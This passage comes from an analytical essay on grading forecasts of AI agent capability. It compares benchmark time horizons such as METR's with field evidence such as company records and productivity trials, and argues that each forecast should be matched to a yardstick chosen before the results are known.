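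### How far a change of yardstick moves the date

The delay rule, doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the ratio between two yardsticks, gives the delay from other changes of yardstick. Agents passed eight hours in newcomers' time in February 2026. A task that takes a maintainer eight hours takes a newcomer 5 to 18 times as long, so agents would reach eight hours in maintainers' time between November 2026 and July 2027 if horizons double every four months, and between June 2027 and July 2028 if they double every seven. For operating a computer by sight, the gap is 40 to 100 times, which moves the eight-hour date to between late 2027 and spring 2028 at the faster rate and into 2029 at the slower one.

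The rule assumes that both yardsticks improve at the same rate. Naam found that benchmark-based estimates at 80 percent success were 33 times as long as the task lengths in OpenAI's records, a gap of five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the date for reaching eight hours moves from autumn 2026 to mid-2028. But OpenAI's 80 percent horizon was 16 minutes in October 2026 and had been doubling about every 19 months. At that pace, it would not reach eight hours until 2034.

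The gap between 2028 and 2034 comes almost entirely from the growth rate, which can be estimated only very roughly from OpenAI's data. If agents had succeeded at 32 percent instead of 35 percent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the 80 percent horizon would have been doubling about every six months and would reach eight hours at the end of 2028.

A scorer can repair the rule by using the doubling time of the slower yardstick and the ratio on the day the faster one reaches the bar. That ratio won't stay fixed. If the two horizons double every d₁ and d₂ months, the ratio after t months is

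R(t) = R(0) × 2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂).

METR's comparison of domains found that the time horizon doubled about every three months on a school mathematics contest and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. If one horizon doubles every four months and another every 20, the ratio between them grows 28-fold in two years. The rule is safer for computer use, which had been improving at about the same rate as software. It may give no date for human review, because if reviewers reject half of the agent's work that passes tests, there is no task length at which half its work is acceptable.

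### Graders who disagree

Published grades of AI forecasts differ in much the same way as the columns of the table. Some of the difference has nothing to do with the yardstick, because the graders also assessed different forecasts.

| Grader | Forecasts graded | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 in AI predictions* | 12 public predictions about 2025 | Mostly case-by-case judgment, with some benchmark scores | 9 expected too much, 1 expected too little |
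| Forecasting Research Institute | Its expert panel's answers to set questions | Benchmark results | The median expert underestimated progress |
| AI Futures Project | Its own scenario, *AI 2027* | The scenario's measurable predictions | Progress at about 65, later 75, percent of the predicted pace |
| Naam | The task lengths in *AI 2027* | Company records at 80 percent success | Task lengths more than 100 times too long |

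The yearly review calls its collection a convenience sample and warns of a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect impressive AI. The sample includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and another prediction that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The only prediction that was correct without reservations was a sceptical one from Gary Marcus. The only one made as early as 2023, the year of forecasts A to D, was Jessica Taylor's prediction that AI would keep failing at some word puzzles that people find easy. She later marked herself wrong for underestimating progress.

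The choice of forecasters must explain at least part of why forecasts look too cautious against benchmarks and too bold under case-by-case judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to its whole panel, so its sample doesn't depend on who chose to make a bold claim. The yearly review includes a forecast of 75 percent on a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2 percent, so that forecast looks much too bold even when graded by a benchmark.

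Scoring the same panel on field evidence would better isolate the effect of the yardstick. According to the yearly review, the institute's experts also predicted that the share of work hours assisted by AI would rise from 2 to 18 percent by 2030. They could turn out to have underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated AI use at work, and only the yardstick would differ between those two results.

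The two gradings of *AI 2027* allow a closer comparison, since they concern one scenario. By November 2026, about 19 months had passed since it appeared in April 2025. At 75 percent of the predicted pace, the world would be in the scenario's fourteenth month, five months behind. Naam's yardstick gives a far larger lag. OpenAI's 16 minutes in October 2026 is almost the same as the best model's 80 percent horizon on METR's tasks in March 2025, which was about 15 minutes, before the scenario appeared. Taken at face value, the records would put agents back at the scenario's starting point.

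Some of that contrast comes from the units, because a modest lag in months can be a large ratio of task lengths on an exponential curve. A five-month lag is a factor of 2.4 if task lengths double every four months and a factor of 32 if they double every month, and the scenario's doublings get faster over time. Naam also compares a METR-style scale with records that may use experts' times. Dividing his factor of 100 by 5 to 18 to adjust for this would still leave a factor of about 6 to 20, a serious error for anyone who used the scenario to plan research work.

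Whether one prediction, which the yearly review lists but had not yet graded, came true depends on the yardstick. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour workdays by mid-2026. By METR's 50 percent horizon, he was right with several months to spare. By the 80 percent horizon, he was too early, since the best measured value that spring was about three hours. He was also too early by OpenAI's records, because its agents were still failing at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October.

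Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a less ambiguous forecast in the same list. He expected a two-week horizon at 50 percent reliability on METR's tasks, or similar ones, around the start of 2028. If the working week that Faisal reports is a 50 percent horizon, one more doubling would bring it to two weeks by spring 2027, and Greenblatt's date would be eight to ten months too late.

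## Which yardstick should settle which kind of forecast?

Schrittwieser's prediction about eight-hour workdays came true if judged by METR's 50 percent horizon but failed if judged by OpenAI's records. More data from either source wouldn't settle which one should count. One position is to score forecasts by benchmarks, and another is to score them by field evidence, meaning measurements of AI in people's actual work.

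### The case for benchmarks

Supporters of benchmarks argue that benchmarks should settle these forecasts, which were worded as predictions of what AI would be able to do. Fixed, repeatable conditions give the best measure of ability, they argue, whereas workplace results also reflect people's habits, the tools around the model and how quickly companies adopt it.

The older forecasts were worded as claims about ability. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo set aside how much computing power an AI would need, because he expected that the hard part would usually be doing a task at all. In November 2023, *AI Timelines* gave estimates of when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, that of Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, was 13, and that of Ege Erdil of Epoch AI was 40. Doing a remote job takes more than passing a test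 that resembles it. Requests are unclear and colleagues forget to mention things, and an AI that can't cope with this can't replace the person. This is a good reason to reject narrow tests, but not to wait for adoption, because a company may keep a person in a job for years after an AI could do it.

One weakness of fixed conditions is that the tasks can leak into training data. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin identified in METR's original suite, 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions and another 10 of tasks that were public without their solutions. A model that saw a solution in training may be remembering it instead of working it out. But METR can write new, private tasks and run old and new models on the same ones. Workplace records don't allow this control because the tasks people delegate change from month to month.

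Benchmark scores also depend on tools, so the premise that only field results do is harder to defend. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, says that METR puts a lot of effort and computing into getting strong performance from each model. The same models may have performed less well with Cursor in METR's trial. For a claim about what AI can do, though, a strong set-up is the right one to test, as long as the tester describes it.

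Adoption may also affect ability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests that products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before developers can fix them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to try products that still fail. If he's right, slow adoption will delay some abilities. But we could still check for those abilities with a realistic test, because an agent that hasn't learned to book trips would fail it.

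### The case for field evidence

Supporters of field evidence argue that it should settle forecasts about agents because people wanted to know what agents would do in real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can score, and developers train models on similar tasks, so good scores may not carry over to other kinds of work.

The reason people care about a forecast doesn't have to determine how we check it. People care about rain because they get wet, but we check a rain forecast with a gauge. Cotra's view of her own record shows why forecasts of technical progress and forecasts of products need separate scores. By 2023 she thought that her 2020 forecast of AI progress had been too slow and that Kokotajlo had been more right, but she had also expected more powerful products by then than had appeared. A single score would hide one of those errors. The purpose of a forecast can still help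 us interpret loose wording, since a reader who asked about "useful" agents presumably didn't mean ones that only pass tests.

The premise about training is the strongest part of this case. In its January note on limitations, METR (2026) points out that developers can train on anything a program can grade. To avoid overstating real performance, a benchmark maker would have to build tasks more realistic than those AI companies train on, which is hard. In August 2025, METR noted that leading models passed 70 to 75 percent of SWE-bench Verified, but thought it unlikely that agents could fully resolve 75 percent of real pull requests.

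But this premise supports human judges more directly than it supports field evidence. In METR's blind review, maintainers judged work on fixed issues, so human judgment can be used under controlled conditions. Supporters of field evidence can rightly reply that such reviews are slow and small, and that they leave out how an agent works with people over weeks. That is a reason to use field evidence for claims about working with people, but it doesn't make a workplace record the better test of whether an agent can write a piece of software alone.

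A benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, but a field measure can remain informative. Becker notes that a measured speedup could keep rising, for example from 1.5 times to 5 times.

### Four cases that strain both positions

Becker gives a reason why an agent that can do a task alone can still slow an expert down, even if the agent's work is correct. Suppose a job has two parts, A and B. The agent can do only A, and doing B requires knowing how A was done. In an invented example, each part takes the expert 30 minutes by hand. With the agent, the expert spends 10 minutes giving instructions and waiting, 25 minutes understanding the agent's version of A, and 30 minutes on B, so the job takes 65 minutes instead of 60. A forecast that agents would be able to do A was right, but a forecast that they would speed up this expert was wrong, so the same yardstick can't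 settle both.

Higher reliability would reduce the time spent on checking, but developers would still have to learn how A works. Becker suggests that AI output might have to be right 95 to 99 percent of the time before developers could accept it quickly, though he hasn't measured that threshold.

Other agents raise output without raising value. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Amazon dropped a leaderboard of its staff's token use (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes) and that Uber used up its AI budget in four months. Both companies had found that more tokens didn't mean more output. More output doesn't always mean more value either, because developers can produce more code that nobody needed. A field measure is therefore not automatically closer than a benchmark to what people care about. Somebody has to show that it measures something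 a customer or employer would pay for.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that about half of agents' test-passing work would not be merged. How much this favors field evidence, or at least human review, over tests depends on the forecast. A change to scikit-learn has to follow the conventions of a large shared project, so tests would be too lenient a measure for a forecast that agents will take over the maintenance of old software. An app that an agent builds from scratch has no existing maintainers, so its users are better judges of whether it works, and merge rates would be too strict a measure for Ngo's prediction about whole apps.

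A field trial can fail because participants refuse to work without AI. The follow-up trial that METR (2026) reported in February lost some of its keenest AI users this way. Such refusals leave the size of the speedup unknown. They don't prove that it is large or that field evidence can't settle forecasts. Someone scoring a forecast about speed should then record "cannot be told" instead of substituting an available benchmark result.

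Such trials may also get more expensive, because METR expects the extra effort of working without AI to grow. In its survey report, METR suggests a partial alternative: ask people what payment they would accept to lose their AI tools for a month, then take the tools away from some of them, so that everyone has a reason to answer carefully. METR would also put the question to employers. The answers would show what access is worth, but not how many hours it saves.

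### Matching the yardstick to the claim

The yardstick should depend on what the forecast claimed. A forecast that agents would be able to do something on their own should be tested by whether they succeed unaided on that kind of task, at the reliability the task needs. A forecast that agents would be useful should be tested with trials or records of output. A forecast about the rate of progress needs a long series of results on one fixed measure.

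For ability, the reliability requirement is the hardest part to apply, because fitted horizons are least trustworthy away from the 50 percent point. The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* concludes that METR's figures overstate ability at 80 percent success by roughly a factor of ten, because METR doesn't model how much tasks vary in difficulty. METR's own alternative fits instead raised the 80 percent horizons, by up to a factor of two. With errors this large in dispute, a scorer should prefer a success rate measured directly on tasks like those in the forecast, when one is available.

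A forecast that AI will beat people also needs a measure of how well people do. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines an AI's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to the human rate. Against METR's existing testers, Claude had basically caught up. But if people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date of reaching human level moved by less than a year, from early 2026 to late 2026, so the uncertainty in minutes matters much less for scoring a dated forecast.

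Forecasts about usefulness should be scored on the outcome they predict. A trial can measure whether people finish the same work sooner, and release records can show whether they ship more software. Surveys are a poor substitute. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared people's beliefs about their productivity with measurements of the same quantity for the same people, so nobody has a reliable way to correct surveys of other workers.

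The rule for rates of progress is hard to follow because nobody can keep a measure fixed for long. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, it thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which would mean that the quantity it was estimating had changed slightly too. Running old models on the new tasks helps because it puts old and new models on one scale. Longer tasks create a different problem. A commenter under *You're gonna need a bigger boat* expects that as tasks get longer, they will become exponentially harder to build and time and also less valid, partly because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained.

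METR's time-horizon series is good evidence about the average growth rate so far, but weak evidence about whether growth is speeding up. In the same reanalysis of METR's data, four growth curves fit equally well. With steady exponential growth, the horizon would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. With one accelerating curve, it would do so between July 2028 and March 2032.

### What the rule picks for the old forecasts

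| Forecast | Kind of claim | Yardstick that fits | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten-minute computer tasks | Ability | Unaided success across office tasks, compared with people | How often the AI must win |
| A: whole apps | Ability | Finished apps that work for their users | The success rate, and which apps are too complex to count |
| B: multi-day plans | Ability, compared with the best people | Plans that hold up for days, at a high success rate | How high, and how long a day is |
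| C: length of tasks | Ability | Success across nearly all intellectual work | Which tasks are "relevant" |
| C: acceleration | Rate of progress | A long series, and the pace of AI research | How much acceleration would confirm it |
| D: payment site | Feasibility | One working site, which an expert has checked for security | Whether one success is enough |

None of the forecasts in these rows requires evidence of wide adoption, so company records alone can't settle them. The records still help when they show agents succeeding at realistic tasks without help, as OpenAI's October figures do. But the sampled tasks have to resemble those in the forecast, and research jobs inside an AI company are a poor substitute for a payment website.

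A software time horizon alone can't confirm Ngo's prediction about ten-minute tasks, because he clearly meant computer work in general, including programs that people operate by looking at a screen. He listed blurring an image in Photoshop as a one-minute task and online errands as one-hour tasks. He also wanted to judge AI's business plans by their average across all the businesses that the consultancy McKinsey had advised, which supports averaging over many ten-minute tasks as well.

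Kokotajlo asked about agents that are at least as coherent as a typical human professional when carrying out multi-day plans. That supports requiring a high success rate, though a typical professional is a lower standard than the "best humans" in Ngo's list. The choice matters little for the end of 2025, because agents fell short of both standards.

Kokotajlo also planned to check his prediction of acceleration by watching how fast AI research was going and noticing when automation began to speed it up. METR's investigation at Anthropic is closer to that test than the horizon chart is, even though METR couldn't say exactly how much of the speedup came from AI. When a commenter asked what would separate his number from Ngo's in 2025, Kokotajlo replied that their views wouldn't diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late". By his account, then, results from 2025 could do little to show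 which of them was right.

### Choosing after the results are in

A scorer who already knows the results can pick a yardstick to suit a favourite forecaster. If each of four independent yardsticks had a 40 percent chance of favouring a forecast, at least one would favour it 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). Real yardsticks are related, which lowers the figure, but a scorer who is free to choose will still usually find one that favours the forecast.

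Witkin thinks METR should arguably have made its main result the graph of the messier half of its tasks, on which no model exceeded 30 percent success. His reason is that messier tasks are more like real software work, which would be just as true if models had done well on them. But he chose the graph after seeing the results, which comes close to choosing a yardstick because of the result it gives. Anyone in his position should ask whether they would keep the same yardstick if the result had come out the other way.

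METR led with the slowdown in the headline for its 2025 trial, even though this went against many of its researchers' belief that AI was advancing quickly. It did so partly because a headline chosen to fit that belief would mislead readers if the belief was wrong. After many readers took the result of its time-horizon paper to cover all tasks, rather than just automatically scored software tasks, METR also regretted not making the paper's limits clearer in places.

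The best remedy is to choose the measure before anyone knows the outcome. One commenter tried to do this for Ngo's predictions by writing prediction markets, in which people bet on a question under stated rules for resolving it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" more precisely before its date arrived, and gave it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. A critic's definition may be stricter than the forecaster intended, so it helps to ask the forecaster to accept or correct it while the result is still unknown.

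Forecasters can also check their own predictions early. On 14 January 2026, Cotra used METR's time horizon for software engineering in her predictions for the year. A month later, she wrote in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that those predictions already felt much too conservative. She could recognise the likely miss ten months early because she had named the measure.

It is too late to choose a yardstick for 2023 forecasts before the results are known. A scorer can still read the forecaster's examples before looking at the results, and write down the reason for each choice. Someone who doesn't know the results could also pick the yardstick. Any allowance the forecaster made for strict judges should count only once, so a scorer who accepts Ngo's nine-month margin should not also use a lenient standard.

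### Does a range let everyone claim success?

When a forecast's wording allows several yardsticks, the scorer should report a verdict for each. One objection is that forecasters will then cite only the verdict that favours them and never have to admit a mistake. An enthusiast can cite the 50 percent horizon, and a sceptic can cite the company records.

A forecast should be scored only by yardsticks that fit its claim, and anyone comparing forecasters has to use the same yardstick for all of them rather than let each choose their own. Under any single yardstick, for example, Ngo's forecast about whole apps and the survey's forecast about a payment site can't both be about right. Some forecasts fail under every yardstick, such as the prediction that Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

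A scorer can also use a range in a numerical score. Suppose five yardsticks fit a forecast equally well, and the event happened according to three of them but not the other two. The scorer can calculate the Brier score under each yardstick and average them.

| Stated probability | Calculation | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 | 0.33 |
| 60% | (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 5 | 0.24 |
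| 50% | (3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25) / 5 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 90 percent was right on three of the five readings but still scores worse than someone who answered 50 percent to everything. Giving a vague forecast a very high probability is therefore risky, because it scores well only if nearly every reasonable reading comes true. Weighting the readings equally is a judgment, and the scorer should set the weights before looking at the results.
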